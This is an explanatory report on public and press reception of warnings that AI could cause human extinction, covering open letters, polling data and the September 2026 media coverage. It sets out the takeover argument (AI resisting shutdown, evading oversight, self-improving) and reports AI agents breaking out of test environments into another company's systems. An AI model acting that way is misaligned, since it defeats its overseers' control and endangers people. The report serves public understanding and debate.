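# Warnings of human extinction from AI: how the public and the press receive them, and whether they work as marketing

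## What are the warnings and announcements, and who makes them?

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they build could cause human extinction. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Many of their researchers agree, as do some university scientists and campaign groups, but other scientists think the idea far-fetched. People also argue about whether the public believes the warnings, how the press handles them, and whether they are a form of advertising. The day after company heads signed the best-known warning, in May 2023, *The real reason companies are warning* (Griffin, 2023) called it "something like a reverse marketing campaign", though Griffin also thought the danger "very real indeed".

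People tend to confuse three kinds of statement in this debate. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all people, or permanently take control from them. An AGI announcement is a claim that artificial general intelligence has arrived or is near. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but companies' definitions vary. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Third, companies occasionally declare a particular model too dangerous to release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

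Some of these statements are much easier for outsiders to check than others. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year can be checked when that year comes, provided people agree on what AGI is. A withheld model already exists, and others can eventually test it or build an equivalent. An extinction warning mostly concerns machines that nobody has built yet, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be alive to confirm the warning. A speaker can make one kind of statement without the others, for example by predicting AGI next year while thinking it harmless, but a single company often makes several at once. Axios reported that OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 amid talk of a "generational leap" toward AGI. The same report quoted the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

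### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every task. Most extinction warnings are about superintelligence, not the chatbots now on sale, but headlines often omit this distinction. The companies closest to building it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier AI companies, meaning those that train the most capable models. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) traces the term "frontier AI" back at least to 2018, and objects that frontiers in American history meant land grabs and gold rushes, and gave people permission to exploit what they found there.

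P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and an online community devoted to careful reasoning, and spread widely in 2023. Estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

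People also mean different outcomes. Some mean that everyone dies, others that civilisation collapses or that humans lose control of society. These outcomes are easily confused, as reports of Amodei's much-repeated estimate of 10% to 25% show. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from early 2024, gave it as the chance that AI could destroy humanity, whereas Scribner gave the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". A reader who sees only the number cannot tell which claim Amodei was making.

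A doomer is someone who thinks AI will likely cause human extinction. The label is mostly hostile, and people seldom use it for themselves. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, for example, uses it for people who stand in the way of the techno-utopia he expects.

### Why researchers disagree about extinction

People who think AI could cause human extinction usually start with the problem of controlling it. Developers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system's goals can differ from what its developers intended. Researchers call this misalignment, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that it may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or ability. A capable system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve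 that goal once off. The next step in the argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors and each generation builds the next faster than people could. If that happened, the systems' makers might no longer be able to understand them. A misaligned superintelligence could then copy itself, evade oversight, attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Scribner also describes a path that doesn't require a misaligned system, in which people use very powerful AI to make such weapons themselves.

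Researchers who reject these warnings do so for different reasons. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who now runs AMI Labs, argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves, and rates AI doom as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Others doubt that superintelligence is coming. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) mentions serious researchers who put the risk at effectively zero because they think the field is not heading for the jump in capability that the warnings assume. A more limited objection is that an AI would still need to get far better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, found that the systems of its time could not cause a loss of control. Some scholars apply the word "catastrophic"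 to other harms, as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford has done with misinformation, disruption to work, bias and loss of privacy.

### The statements that the debate keeps returning to

The oldest of these warnings was a passing remark Altman made in early June 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and had not yet launched OpenAI. In an on-stage interview at a conference held by the rental company Airbnb, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015) included the remark in a list of Altman's "choice thoughts", along with others on a financial bubble and nuclear power. Altman asked nothing of the audience, but Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reported that he also said in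 the interview that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety.

Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* points out that the remark now circulates without its date and often without its second half. The article takes the remark as an acknowledgement that powerful technology brings both promise and responsibility, and denies that it was a forecast. That reading is generous, because the remark is a forecast, though a heavily hedged one. It is weak evidence of what Altman believes today, but it shows that he talked this way before he had an AI product to sell.

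The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names in the first days, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited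 scientists in the field, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The total later reached 31,810, but no pause followed. The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter's body, although people often remember it as the first big extinction letter. The nearest passages are about "loss of control of our civilization" and nonhuman minds that might replace us.

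Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a single-sentence statement of 22 words, saying that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. So did Hinton, Bengio, the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not. The statement does not call for a pause, a law or a budget. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, its purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others shared their concern. Its brevity probably helps explain how three competitors could sign the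 same text, but it also left critics free to ask what the signatories meant to do about the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 first signatories, and the Future of Life Institute later put the total at 134,015. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed an unusual mix of signatories, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Nobel laureates,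 a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and evangelical leaders, but no head of a frontier AI company. The same piece quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

In 2026 people inside the companies took the lead in issuing warnings. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei, who had signed it, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI's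 AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been a contained test.

The essay proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting. He dismissed the 2023 proposal for a pause, saying that pausing with models that weak would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed the call the same day.

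In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also objected that p(doom) tends to suggest a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

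### Who is speaking, and what they stand to gain

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that company founders and chief scientists have increasingly taken up a cause that once belonged to AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. This makes it more important than before to know who is giving a warning.

Company heads have the most obvious interest. They gain when investors and customers believe the technology is immensely powerful, and they lose if a government shuts them down. This may be why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a call to make the risk a priority, while Amodei rejects a halt to development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and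 boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei complains in the September essay that Anthropic's work on risk gets it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means rules that favour the firms they are supposed to restrain.

Researchers inside the companies also have a financial stake in their employers' success, but they can be blunter. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which was his personal estimate and not the company's. It is hard to say how many of his colleagues agree. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count of those who signed the July statement, which lists 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Together they make up about 4% of the three workforces, with senior staff over-represented.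 Employees who didn't sign do not necessarily disagree with the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement did not come purely from employees.

People who have left AI companies are harder to accuse of selling anything, at least if they kept no shares. Hinton quit Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web notes that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but did not call it fake.

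Academics such as Bengio and Russell have no model to market, but they have a milder interest in reputation and research money. The 2023 letter asked for public funding of a field in which some of its signatories work. Campaigners depend on donations and attention, which concern about AI brings them, and they often find the companies' warnings too soft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, accused the July statement of "softpedaling" because it began with AI's potential for a "dramatically better future". Soares argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a near-certain chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by describing the better commutes.

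Those who dismiss the danger have interests of their own. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and LeCun runs one. Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, observed in 2024 that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia agree that AI is enormously powerful, and that this belief is flattering to anyone who works on AI.

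## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how much does it weigh with them?

The share of Americans who take seriously the idea that AI could end humanity ranges from a sixth to three-quarters across polls. Much of this variation comes from the wording of the questions, since people can worry about a possibility without thinking it likely. Very few Americans count AI among the political issues that matter most to them.

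### YouGov's series since 2023

The longest run of comparable figures comes from the polling firm YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) found 43% among 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, reported a drop to 36% among 1,110 adults surveyed from 27 November to 3 December 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% among 1,112 citizens at the end of June. YouGov (2026) found 45% among 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

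A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of five or six. The rise during 2025 is therefore only just larger than chance would explain, but the fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery to 45% are too large to be due to chance. In spring 2026, concern was about where it had been three years earlier, despite many warnings and far more capable models in between. The share who were very concerned also changed little, from 19% in April 2023 to 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026.

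The first poll's timing and question order may have affected its result. It came twelve days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the question before the one on extinction quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from social media and the press, YouGov ran a different version on 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April. This version asked about the pause later in the questionnaire. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible. The result was again 46%, so question order probably didn't produce it. But both polls took place within three weeks of the letter, and neither shows what people would have answered when AI was getting less attention.

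In that second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were more concerned (63%) than people who never used them (37%). This is some evidence against the idea that the fear comes from unfamiliarity, although young people may both use AI more and worry more about extinction in general. Under-30s were also twice as likely as the oldest group to be concerned about humanity ending for any reason.

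### The political split

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to have this concern, at 42% and 45% in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but had barely changed for conservatives, at 44%. Subgroups in polls like these often contain only a few hundred people, so each percentage could be off by six points or more, but that error is too small to explain a 19-point rise.

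Other questions produced similar results in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary of a YouGov survey of registered voters, reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The parties had moved apart by February and March 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 citizens how concerned they were that an unspecified technology would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The gap therefore seems to have opened before the warnings of September 2026, though it may have widened afterwards.

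I would not read much into an August 2025 poll that appears to contradict this. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But Democrats more often used their choices on climate change (56% to 12%) and a pandemic (35% to 19%). A Democrat who rated AI fourth would not have been counted in the AI figure, however worried they were.

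The cause of the split is uncertain. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk. Supporters often take their cue from a president, while opponents react against him. That would explain the liberal rise better than the conservative figure, which Trump's dismissals have not lowered. The difference is also one of degree, since in the Politico poll the article describes, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

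The parties differ more about AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called those risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. "AI risks" can include lost jobs and misinformation, so these answers don't measure belief in extinction.

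### The polls of autumn 2026

People inside AI companies issued a series of warnings in September 2026, and pollsters were asking about them within days. Public First, a London firm working for Politico, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Most reports of the poll gave the total of these three groups, 63%. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. Politico could have reported 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% from the same answers, depending on how much risk it counted.

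Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", the highest figure of the autumn. This included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Company heads who warn of extinction talk a great deal about losing control of autonomous systems, so the public's main fear is somewhat different. But more than 33% may fear autonomous AI, because people who feared both had to choose. The answer is also consistent with the 73%, since people could threaten human survival by using AI to make weapons. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*,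 published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though such harm could fall far short of extinction.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 30 October 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A voter might oppose it without believing it could cause extinction, for example because of jobs or the power it would give its owners.

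These figures are all American. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a one-question poll from 10 September, asked whether AI ending human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry there too, after a week of warnings, though worry about AI's impact covers more than extinction. Britain and the United States also share a language and much of their news, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world.

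Headlines sometimes made the American answers sound stronger than they were. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) changed Quinnipiac's word "concerned" to "fear". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered Politico's poll, but the group it describes is only a majority if it includes people who called the risk moderate.

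### Why the figures differ

Two other polls widen the range. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

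| Poll | What people had to judge | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI will destroy humanity | Likely | 53% |
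| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern about the possibility that AI ends the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Likelihood that AI ends the human race | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concern that a technology ends the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
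| YouGov, August 2025 | Most likely causes of extinction, up to three from a list | AI among the choices | 16% |

The highest figures come from questions about what AI "could" do. A person can agree that AI could threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely. WIOD's 2023 figures, for the wording "could someday", were in the high seventies, and Quinnipiac's 2026 figure, for "could potentially", was 73%. The two questions differ in other ways, but the similar results are a reason not to treat Quinnipiac's figure as a sudden surge.

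"Concerned about the possibility" is more ambiguous, because some respondents probably answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and others according to how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks extinction quite likely may have decided that worrying is pointless. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, which shows how easily people express concern when a pollster names a danger. AI came fifth of the nine causes YouGov listed, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

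In the same poll, YouGov first asked about humanity ending from any cause, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about AI ending humanity, 46% were concerned, even though extinction by AI can't be more probable than extinction in general. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the broader event that includes it. The three-point difference is within the margin of error, but concern about nuclear weapons and world war exceeded the general figure by far more. Naming a cause evidently brings out concern that people did not report when asked the general question.

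People asked whether AI is "likely" to end humanity have to judge a probability, which is closer to what most readers of these polls want to know. Three polls that used the word still got 27%, 44% and 53%, perhaps partly because "destroy humanity", like p(doom), covers more outcomes than "go extinct" does. Registered voters also differ from adults at large. If a question gives no date, respondents have to pick their own, and the date can change the answer a great deal. In April 2023 YouGov found that 18% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, for any reason, and 51% within a thousand. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, dealt with this by asking 2,444 adults separately about extinction risk over 10 years and over 50. The word "realistic", used in British polling, could mean anything from probable to merely not absurd.

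When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction, 16% chose AI. Two months earlier, 43% had told the same firm they were concerned about AI ending the human race. AI again ranked fifth, after nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Alien invasion got 2%. Limiting the choices filters out much of the agreement that people give easily, but it also hides people who take AI seriously and rank other dangers higher.

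The share of people who "believe" the extinction warnings depends on what counts as belief. Most Americans accept that AI could end humanity, somewhere between a quarter and a half call it likely, and perhaps one in six feels strongly about it or ranks it among the main threats.

### How much it weighs

Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them, as opposed to whether they agree with a statement about it. The Argument measured something close to this by asking the same voters to name their top two issues, and only 6% included AI. Of all voters, 25% expected extinction but did not include AI.

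That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly two-thirds of the people who ranked AI that highly did not think extinction likely, and must have had other reasons. The magazine's headline that the 25% "don't care" goes too far, because a voter with two choices may pick the cost of living and health care and still care about AI.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs explained the gap by saying that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and then opinion can move fast. Jain compared it with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but the polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain and Yank-Jacobs also pointed out that voters oppose banning automation in most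 industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. This fits their explanation, but it is evidence about jobs. People can watch AI take over a colleague's work, but they get no such early experience of extinction, and Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue salient.

Alternatively, many of the 27% may not hold the belief very firmly. Respondents who have never thought about extinction by AI still have to tick a box, and the alien-invasion result shows that a fair number will tick the alarming one. If so, there is little gap to explain, because the belief was never strong enough to guide a vote. A frightening incident should push AI up voters' lists of priorities if the danger merely seems distant to them, but if their belief is shallow, they may be frightened for a few weeks and then return to their usual concerns. Asking The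 Argument's two questions again after September 2026 would be a reasonable test.

Voters may also be less likely to name AI as a top issue because they see no candidate offering a remedy. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, a majority thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to deal with the technology (The Washington Times, 2026).

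Several other harms from AI worry more people than extinction does. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of jobs, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. A decline of human oversight in decision-making, which is a mild, gradual version of losing control to machines, made 57% very concerned and another 23% somewhat concerned. That is about three times as many very concerned people as for extinction, so those who warn about loss of control might find more people receptive if they started with the decline of oversight.

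Each of these explanations could be true of some voters, but polls published so far don't show how many. Jain cautioned that anyone who "knows" the political implications "is lying, honestly".

### How fast people want AI to develop

Large majorities favor slower AI development, and did so before September 2026. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in December 2025 in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute is an interested party, but its result is in line with the others. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reported in May that 71% held that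 view. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64% in an October AP-NORC poll.

Fewer people favor caution when the question mentions a drawback. Few would choose the opposite of "careful", but Politico's poll asked whether America should fall behind other countries in AI for the sake of safer systems. Sputnik reports that 43% found this acceptable, while 37% would rather take the risk to keep the lead, a much narrower margin than eight to two. But 86% in Quinnipiac's poll supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". People accept some kinds of delay, and falling behind a rival country seems to bother them more than delay itself.

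The number of options can also affect people's answers. Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it for the benefits; 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would presumably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. CBS News also found that Americans wanted development slowed, not stopped, which is close to what Amodei asked for.

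### What polls before and after a warning can show

Pollsters seldom ask the same question in the same way shortly before and shortly after a burst of warnings, which they would need to do to measure its effect on opinion. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare and that most surveys are snapshots.

YouGov measured concern before and after the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. Concern was 46% in April and 43% in November, so the statement did not leave a lasting increase, though it could have caused a jump in June that faded by autumn. The April figure was also a poor baseline, because the pause letter had been in the news for two weeks. Concern rose six points between March and June 2025 without an open letter on the scale of those from 2023, so the series can move that much for other reasons or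 by chance.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) covers a longer period but measures a more general concern. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, up to June 2026. The rise coincided with both the first extinction letters and ChatGPT's spread to millions of homes and offices, and Pew's figures cannot separate their effects.

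Quinnipiac offers the best comparison for September 2026, though it concerns daily life rather than extinction. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. At the end of September the figure was 53%. The warnings did not noticeably worsen what people expected for themselves, whatever their effect on fears for humanity. Comparing different pollsters is riskier. The 71% in May and AP-NORC's 64% in October came from different samples and questions, so the lower figure is not evidence that the warnings reassured people about the pace of AI.

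Even with perfectly timed polls before and after a warning, its effect would be hard to isolate, because warnings often coincide with other events. In September 2026, Americans heard Amodei and Altman call for a slowdown while also hearing that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. A rise in concern might be a response to the break-in, which would have been alarming even without the warnings.

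An experiment can avoid this problem by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group of people and not to others. YouGov ran one in April 2023. It asked a third of its respondents only whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57% did. Another third first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, citing profound risks, and 61% supported it. The remaining third also read critics' objections, and 60% supported it. Each group had only about 330 people, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

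## How does the press report extinction warnings?

In September 2026, when the subject was getting more attention than ever before, much of the coverage quoted extinction warnings accurately but gave readers no way to judge them. The outlets that did better mostly asked simple questions, such as what the speaker owned and what he had seen firsthand.

### The September 2026 warnings

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media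 Tour Has Begun* (2026) points out that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him within minutes, according to Israel Hayom (2026), an Israeli newspaper that relayed the Journal's account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for preventing misalignment in a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, another research leader at the company, as saying that senior employees were generally more worried than others.

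Within days Coxon had spoken to Wired, Time, Axios and Anderson Cooper of CNN, and had a Wikipedia article. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a Fortune commentary (Forlini, 2026). Sceptical pieces appeared the same day, and attacks on Coxon's character had already begun. On 15 September NPR broadcast an explainer, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026). Prospect, a British magazine, published a long rebuttal on 7 October.

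Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, and people with more senior jobs had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon's warning. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

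Coxon attributed it to timing, after the recent escapes from test environments. That seems a more direct explanation than anger about data centres, because the escapes were about losing control of AI, while much of the anger was about electricity bills. But both were in the news at the same time, so view counts can't show which was responsible.

News organisations also repeated one another's reporting. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) was a seven-minute interview with a reporter from the Wall Street Journal, which had the exclusive. Someone who watched PBS and read Israel Hayom might have thought that two newsrooms had investigated the story, when both were relaying the Journal's work.

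### What outlets did with the numbers

Coxon's deadline was "the end of the decade", or about 2030, while Hubinger's was a decade from September 2026, or 2036. Axios' first report had all three researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", which made Hubinger's deadline about six years earlier. The technology writer Cal Newport went much further in the title of his piece, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger had given a personal estimate of a danger, and Anthropic had not made any threat.

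Press coverage was also imprecise about audience size. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report of 9 September, Huamani (2026) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can account for several.

A bigger omission was that Forlini, Lichtenberg and Axios all printed Hubinger's 10% figure without explaining where it came from. Like any p(doom), it was a personal judgement, with no past cases to calculate it from. Attentive readers could have guessed this from his words "I personally think". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called such odds chilling if "taken at face value", but readers needed to know whether to take them that way.

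Axios' editors were more direct in a note to readers of the first report. They called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought that members of Congress in particular should know about them. This was better than presenting 10% as a finding, but the editors gave up on appraising the warnings rather early. Although a reporter can't verify a 10% chance of extinction, they can ask Hubinger which outcomes he counts, which step in the argument he is least sure of, and what evidence would change his estimate.

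On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and she replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball describes the exchange in his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton himself has called such figures wild guesses, so an obvious question for Derbyshire to ask next was why he thought this one more reasonable than a much lower one.

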